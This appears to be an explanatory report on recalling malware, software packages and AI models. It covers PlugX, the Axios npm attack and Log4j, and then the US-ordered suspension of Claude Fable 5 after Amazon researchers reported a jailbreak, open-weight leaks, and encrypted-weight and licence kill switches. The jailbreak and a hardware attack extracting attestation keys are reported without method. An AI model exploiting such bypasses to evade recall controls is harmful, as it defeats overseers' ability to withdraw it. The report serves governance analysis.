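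In the United States, the FBI worked through the same server, which French police could now access. Whenever an infected computer made contact, the server requested its address and, if the computer was in the US, sent PlugX a command to delete itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that this had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks by 3 January 2025.

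At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*. The number of computers the FBI cleaned equals about 9% of that total, but the true share can't be calculated because computers' addresses change. In December 2024 the FBI told the court that the rate of disinfection had been consistent since August and that numerous computers were still infected. The steady rate suggests the FBI was not close to finishing, since the rate should have fallen as fewer infected computers remained.

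### Changing people's computers without asking

Owners had no say in any of these removals and mostly learned of them afterwards, if at all. One commenter on Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), a post on the security expert's blog, argued that the government should do this only in an emergency with no other remedy, and that PlugX didn't qualify because it had been active for years. Another replied that the alternative under discussion, cutting infected homes off the internet, would disable every device in the house and leave the computer infected.

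The second reader has the better case here. Few owners knew they had PlugX, it did nothing useful for them, and someone had just bought control of their computers for $7. The same argument would be weaker for a program that some people want, or for a removal tool that touches the owner's files, as Sekoia's USB cleaner did.

The American warrants allowed the FBI to delete PlugX's own files and settings but not to copy the contents of anyone's computer. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to return to the court nine times in all to justify continuing. A federal rule allowed a single judge to approve the whole operation because the damaged computers were in at least five judicial districts. The FBI had tested the delete command and told the court that it did not affect legitimate files, but the affidavit cites no test by anyone independent of the operation.

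The FBI's secrecy is harder to defend. It asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, arguing that publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. By then Sekoia had been publicly describing its takeover of the server for months, and French prosecutors had announced their own clean-up in July.

Eventually, the FBI asked internet providers to notify the affected customers, and government websites carried announcements. An owner whose provider did nothing would have found out only by coming across the news. After an earlier remote search in Texas, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to unseal the warrant, partly to help notify victims.

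### What happens when a registry deletes a package

Developers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download ready-made pieces of code, called packages, from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and Maven Central for Java. Most packages use other packages, and the developer's tools fetch all of them automatically.

Deleting a package from a registry stops new downloads from there but doesn't remove existing copies. Developers' computers cache earlier downloads, and many companies run a mirror, a private store of the packages their staff use, so that they can keep working if the registry fails. Developers also build packages into products that customers install under another name. The registry has no connection to any of these copies, just as an AI developer has none to copied weights, so in the formula for residual copies, r is zero for everything downloaded before the deletion.

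### Axios, online for three hours

In March 2026, an attacker tricked the lead maintainer of Axios into installing malware during a fake business meeting, then used his npm account to publish two malicious versions. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]*, quotes the maintainer's timeline. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) adds the earliest events.

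| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:59, 30 March | The attacker publishes plain-crypto-js 4.2.1, a package containing the malware. |
| 00:05, 31 March | Socket's automatic scanner flags it. |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes Axios 1.14.1, which installs plain-crypto-js. |
| About 01:00 | A second malicious Axios version appears. Users post warnings, and the attacker deletes them. |
| 01:38 | Another member of the Axios project contacts npm. |
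| 03:15 | npm removes both Axios versions. |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js. |

Socket's scanner flagged the malware 15 minutes before the first bad version of Axios came out, but the people who knew about the attack lacked the authority to stop it. Socket could protect its own customers but couldn't delete anything from npm, and the attacker's stolen account had more authority over Axios than the collaborator who was trying to stop the attack. More than half of the 174 minutes passed after that collaborator had contacted npm.

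The compromised axios package reached many machines in about three hours. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) put normal downloads at over 100 million a week, which works out at about 1.7 million in 174 minutes. Only projects set to accept the newest version would have received the malware. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reported that it ran in 3% of affected environments. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* counted at least 135 computers contacting the attacker's server, but a security company normally sees only its own customers' machines. The job that signed OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded the compromised package, so OpenAI replaced its certificate.

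The removal also left copies elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues at Google told companies to clear their caches and shared stores so that a later installation wouldn't bring the malware back. Nearly three weeks after the attack, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) was still advising organisations to search for cached copies.

Socket found the same malware inside two other npm packages, both based on the AI program OpenClaw. Their makers had probably included it by accident while the bad version of Axios was the latest. Removing that version did not remove the malware from these packages.

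Deleting the package from an infected computer wasn't enough either, because the package had already installed a separate program that gave the attacker remote control. CISA advised restoring such machines to a known safe state and replacing any passwords and keys they had held. Old copies of the package became less dangerous once the attacker's server went offline, since they had to fetch the remote-control program from it.

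CISA also recommended a setting that makes npm ignore any package version less than seven days old. This setting would have blocked the bad Axios versions without a recall, but it also delays urgent fixes by a week unless someone makes an exception.

### Log4j, five years on

Log4j is a free Java package that programs use to keep records of what they do. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw, known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a program by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The Log4j project released a fixed version within days.

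Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, of which roughly 40 million, or 13%, were vulnerable versions. It had reported the same share a year earlier, so the decline seems to have stalled. Download counts don't measure how many copies are running, because an automated system may download the same file every day and a single download can end up in a product with thousands of customers.

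Maven Central could cut the figure by deleting the old versions, but it keeps them so that existing projects still build. Deletion broke builds on npm in 2016, when a developer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package that thousands of projects relied on, mostly indirectly. npm restored it within hours and then restricted developers' right to delete packages. Removing the bad version of Axios was easier because a good version from a few days earlier could replace it, and hardly anyone had come to depend on the bad one.

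### Knowing where the copies are

Many organisations didn't know in 2021 whether they used Log4j. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that nobody had a full list of the products containing it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM), lists the packages in a program and their versions. It lets an organisation look up a dangerous package instead of searching every machine for it. Suppose a company has inventories for 400 of its 500 programs, and one program in ten contains the package. The company will quickly find about 40 affected programs and miss about ten. It can't deliberately fix the missed programs until someone discovers them, so the share of copies on record limits r, however good the repairs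 are.

The inventory also has to date from the time of installation. The Axios malware erased its installer after running and left a folder that looked like a harmless package, so someone inspecting the folder later could easily find nothing wrong. Larsen and colleagues recommended checking lockfiles, in which npm records the exact version of each package at installation.

Once a copy is found, it still has to be repaired. If the package is inside a purchased product, the customer usually has to wait for the product's maker to release an update.

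Inventories can also omit packages that a product uses only indirectly. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to keep an inventory, but it only has to list the packages a product uses directly. In December 2021, Google researchers found that more than 80% of the Maven Central packages affected by Log4Shell used Log4j only through other packages, often about five steps removed.

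## Withdrawing AI models: hosted services, licensed copies and open weights

How a developer can withdraw an AI model depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs, and users only send it requests. Turning it off resembles TikTok's shutdown of its service in January 2025, after which the app stopped working on phones that still had it. A licensed copy runs on a customer's own machines under a contract. It resembles an app that needs a valid certificate, but only if the developer has built in a permission check. Open weights are closest to a package on npm, because the site that published them can delete its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded.

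Revoking a certificate can block an app, but it can't block a model's weights in the same way. macOS can refuse to open an app because Apple built a check into the part of the system that starts programs. Weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it, and the operating system treats that file like any other data, such as a photo. The system may check the signature of the program that loads the weights, but if Apple revoked that program's certificate, the user could open the same weights in one of many other free programs.

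A blocklist of hashes would not help much, because people routinely change most of a model's weights when they compress it to run on a smaller computer or train it further for a particular task.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both.

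Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of that day. The table adds times from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and from copies of service notices in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

| US Eastern time | Event |
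|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got round the model's safeguards. |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order. |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access. |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions. |
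| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5. |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own products. |

Anthropic posted its notice three hours and 29 minutes after receiving the order, and users lost access to Fable 5 within about five hours. Android remote removal can reach a connected phone faster, but not phones that are switched off. Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's servers, so in the formula for residual copies both r and q can be close to 1.

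The published times show when companies announced the suspension, which may differ from when the last request went through. Amazon's notice, for instance, shows that the order had reached Amazon by 9:26 p.m., but not that Amazon had finished carrying it out.

### When each cloud stopped and restarted

Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run them in their own clouds, and through other companies' products. Each of these companies had to withdraw Fable 5 separately.

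| Service | Stopped | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own products | Notice at 8:50 p.m. on 12 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice at 9:26 p.m. on 12 June | Working by 2:50 a.m. on 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Google Cloud | Probably 12 June, time unclear | Soon after 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably 12 June, time unclear | Soon after 1 July |

The time for Amazon's restoration comes from *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod. Its test succeeded through Amazon's US service, but requests through the worldwide service returned errors, and another Amazon entry point didn't recognise the model. A cloud provider can therefore list a model as active before every route to it works.

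GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot programming assistant on 12 June and announced its return on 1 July (GitHub, 2026). The dates for Google and Microsoft are less certain. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record Fable 5's arrival on 9 June but neither its suspension nor its return. On 30 June, Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) described Microsoft promoting other Claude models while Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic announced the same day that it would restore access on all three clouds as quickly as possible, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that this happened soon after 1 July.

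Companies with products built on Fable 5 also had to respond. The note-taking service Notion disabled the model at 3:04 a.m. on 13 June, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), which would be 11:04 p.m. on the 12th in Washington if the log uses UTC. Customers' automated agents kept running because they switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, whereas a customer whose certificate is revoked usually has no fallback until a replacement arrives.

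In its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for less obvious connections to the models. A company's software might request a model through an alias, a general name that points to the current version, or through a secondary platform that forwards requests. The firm told companies to confirm that no such platform was still sending requests to the suspended models.

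### What the government and Anthropic gave as the reason

The government was concerned about foreign espionage and cyberattacks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was the jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon had reported.

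David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Sacks's account beside Anthropic's. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access.

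Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the threat. In a demonstration the company had seen, the jailbreak turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every other model the company tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

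Those tests are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although Anthropic ran them itself. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response was out of proportion. But the tests don't rule out a worse jailbreak, which officials had reason to fear in a model so good at hacking. The government could have made a more convincing case by consulting more widely. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export-control bureau told Congress there had been no review by other agencies and said none was required.

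Anthropic got the order lifted by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the cloud company Vercel that the model was the same as before and only the classifiers had changed. A developer can add a classifier to a hosted model for every user at once, but people who hold open weights can run them without it.

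### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered foreign nationals living in America, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone could also bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

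Mythos 5 was easier to restore in part because it had few, known users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations. Anthropic could check a customer against that list, but it couldn't check the nationality of each member of the public. To withdraw a model from only some users, a host has to know who its users are before the order arrives.

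Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without the usual rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described extending export controls to models and access to them as unprecedented.

As Harvard Law Review notes, it remains unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The weights never left the servers, and export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law went that far. The department withdrew the letter before any court ruled on it, so *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) goes too far in treating the episode as formal confirmation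 that deemed-export rules apply to cloud models.

### WizardLM-2 and the copies Microsoft couldn't withdraw

In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, and deleted it from GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face within hours. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output.

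By then several people had downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. Microsoft had released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute them, so it had no obvious legal ground to demand that the copies be removed.

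The cloud company OctoAI had also started running the largest version for its customers. Later that week, it published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, which described Microsoft's withdrawal and still invited readers to try the model. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the French model Microsoft had based it on, so a search for WizardLM would have missed it.

The withdrawal didn't mean Microsoft had found the model dangerous, so people who kept copies may have had little reason to delete them. A warning about a real danger might persuade more people to delete their copies, but it would also advertise the model to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

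### Can anyone recall open weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that nobody can recall weights after release, and most writers on the subject agree. Anyone who has the files can copy them and run them without connecting to the developer. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights for download within about a week. Meta's takedown requests removed some links while copies continued to spread.

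A government might be able to stop most people from using an open-weight model without finding every copy. It could ban sites such as Hugging Face from offering the model and cloud companies from running it. This is plausible for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most users therefore rely on a hosting company or rent several specialised chips.

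The argument is much weaker for small models. The smallest WizardLM-2 had seven billion parameters, which take up 3.5 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a laptop. A ban on cloud use would not affect someone running it at home.

Enforcement would also be harder than the reply implies. A hosting company can see which models it offers, but a company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't know what its customers load onto them. Customers could rename the model, as OctoAI had done openly, or alter it. Hosts in countries that didn't adopt the ban could keep serving the model.

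Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, but 95% of its use goes through hosting companies that would obey a ban. The ban would cut use by up to 95% but leave all 10,000 downloaded copies in existence. That could greatly reduce harm from many casual users, such as people making fake sexual images of others. It would help little if the danger was that one skilled group might use the model to build a weapon, because that group needs only one copy and has the most reason to keep it.

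A ban on hosts is therefore worth having for some harms, but it only restricts use, and copies of released weights still can't be recalled.

### Encrypted weights and keys for approved hardware

Developers sometimes need to put a model on a customer's machines without publishing it, for example because the customer's data can't leave the building. A contract alone gives the developer little control. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. The copy contained a watermark, which can help identify the source of a leak but can't stop the model from running.

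A stronger design keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only to approved hardware. It works in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file.
2. The customer's server starts in a protected mode, in which the processor and AI chips keep the contents of memory hidden from the server's owner.
3. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. This process is called attestation.
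4. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
5. If both pass, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of the server can open.

To recall the model, the developer stops its service from releasing the key. This works even if the program that loads the file skips signature checks, because no program can use the weights without the key.

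The components are already on sale. Nvidia's AI chips have had a protected mode since the H100 generation, and Microsoft's cloud can release keys based on attestation. Google sells its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, including some with no internet connection, and uses Nvidia's protected mode there. So far, the main aim has been to stop customers from copying the weights or others from seeing customers' data. Recalling a dangerous model this way is still mostly a proposal.

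After the developer refuses the key, a server that has already received it can keep running the model from memory, online or offline, until someone restarts the server. The developer can limit this by having the protected software erase the key after a fixed time unless the service renews it. With a 24-hour limit, every such server would stop within a day. A customer with no connection needs a key service on its own premises or a much longer limit, and either option weakens the recall.

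Anyone who has a leaked key and a file encrypted with it can produce an unencrypted copy of the weights. Changing the key later protects only files encrypted with the new one. Giving each customer a different key limits how many files one leaked key can open, but the model can still spread from a single decrypted copy.

The customer also has physical access to the hardware that is supposed to keep the key secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that a device costing under $1,000 could read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel systems, which could let an unprotected machine pass as an approved one. On AMD systems they recovered secret signing keys from software running in the protected mode. Chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will resist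 this kind of physical attack. Key release may therefore work reliably against a customer who neglects to stop using a model, but much less so against one determined to keep it.

Protected hardware also makes a ban on open weights harder to enforce, because its encryption can hide a customer's banned model from the cloud company that owns the machine, just as it hides a developer's weights from the customer.

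### Licences that have to be renewed

A simpler design gives the customer a licence file with an expiry date. The program that runs the model checks the file's signature and date, and stops working when the licence expires. After the developer stops renewing the licence, the copy can run for at most the length of one licence. Short-lived website certificates work the same way.

Microsoft already sells speech-recognition and translation models as packaged programs that customers run on their own servers. The standard version stops answering requests if it fails to reach Microsoft's billing service ten times in a row, at intervals of 10 to 15 minutes, so a disconnected copy works for about two hours. For customers who are always offline, Microsoft supplies a licence file with a fixed end date, which it can't bring forward on a machine it can't reach. Microsoft built these checks to make sure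 customers pay, but the same checks would work equally well for a safety recall.

The program that runs the model checks the renewable licence, so a customer with unencrypted weights can load them into another program without the check. A customer may also be able to set back the computer's clock. A renewable licence can therefore stop an unwilling customer only if the weights are encrypted and the clock is trustworthy.

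If the private key that signs the licences leaks, anyone who has it can issue licences that never expire. The developer then has to send every copy an update that rejects the old key, and offline copies won't get it. A leaked signing key is less damaging than a leaked decryption key, because honest customers will install the update and the weights may still be secret.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed building a secure module into AI chips so that they would need a regularly renewed licence to run at full performance. The scheme, which remains a proposal, could stop even an open-weight model on a particular machine, whichever program loads the weights. But it would also stop everything else on the chip, and it wouldn't affect chips already in use.

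Each of these designs can also stop a model that nobody wants to recall. A hospital could lose a working system if the renewal service fails. Customers who fought the revocation of website certificates would have similar reasons to resist a kill switch in their AI models.

### Why signing a model doesn't control it

Several companies now sign models, including Nvidia, which signs those in its own catalogue. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a shared signing tool. The tool signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files, so users can check where the model came from and whether it has been tampered with, as they can with a signed program.

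But checking the signature is a separate, optional step, and programs that run models will generally load unsigned ones. If a developer revoked its signature, a user could ignore the revocation or delete the signature, and the weights would still work.

In one common way of signing, the signer gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and a public log records that the signature was made during that time. The signature then remains valid indefinitely, like that of a timestamped Windows program. This method doesn't rely on revocation, so to withdraw trust from a model, the publisher would have to put it on a separate list and persuade people to check that list.

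Signing can still support a recall within a single organisation. A company could configure its servers to load only signed models on an approved list, then recall a model by removing it from the list. This works because the company controls its servers, so it gives the developer no power over copies elsewhere.

### What EU law means by withdrawal and recall

The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal and recall separately. Withdrawal is any measure aimed at preventing an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, which is close to delisting. Recall is any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it after it has reached the organisations that use it.

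Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, which is slower than Anthropic's 90-minute warning. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

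The Act defines recall for AI systems, meaning complete products, but Article 93 applies the word to models. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because the provider can disable it. For open weights, it is unclear what a provider would have to do, since returning a copied file would serve no useful purpose and the provider cannot disable it. Article 93 makes no exception for open weights, but it applies to the provider, not to people who have downloaded the model.

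Both definitions also depend on what a measure aims to achieve. A developer that deleted its weights from Hugging Face and asked users to delete their copies could argue that it had carried out a recall, even if most copies kept running. The Act sets no share of copies that a recall must stop and no general deadline for stopping them. It doesn't mention encrypted weights, key services or expiring licences.

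The Act also does not expressly require developers of general-purpose models to build in a means of recall before release. It does require a stop button or something similar for high-risk AI systems, under rules that start to apply in December 2027. That button is for the person overseeing one system, and does not let the developer stop the other copies.
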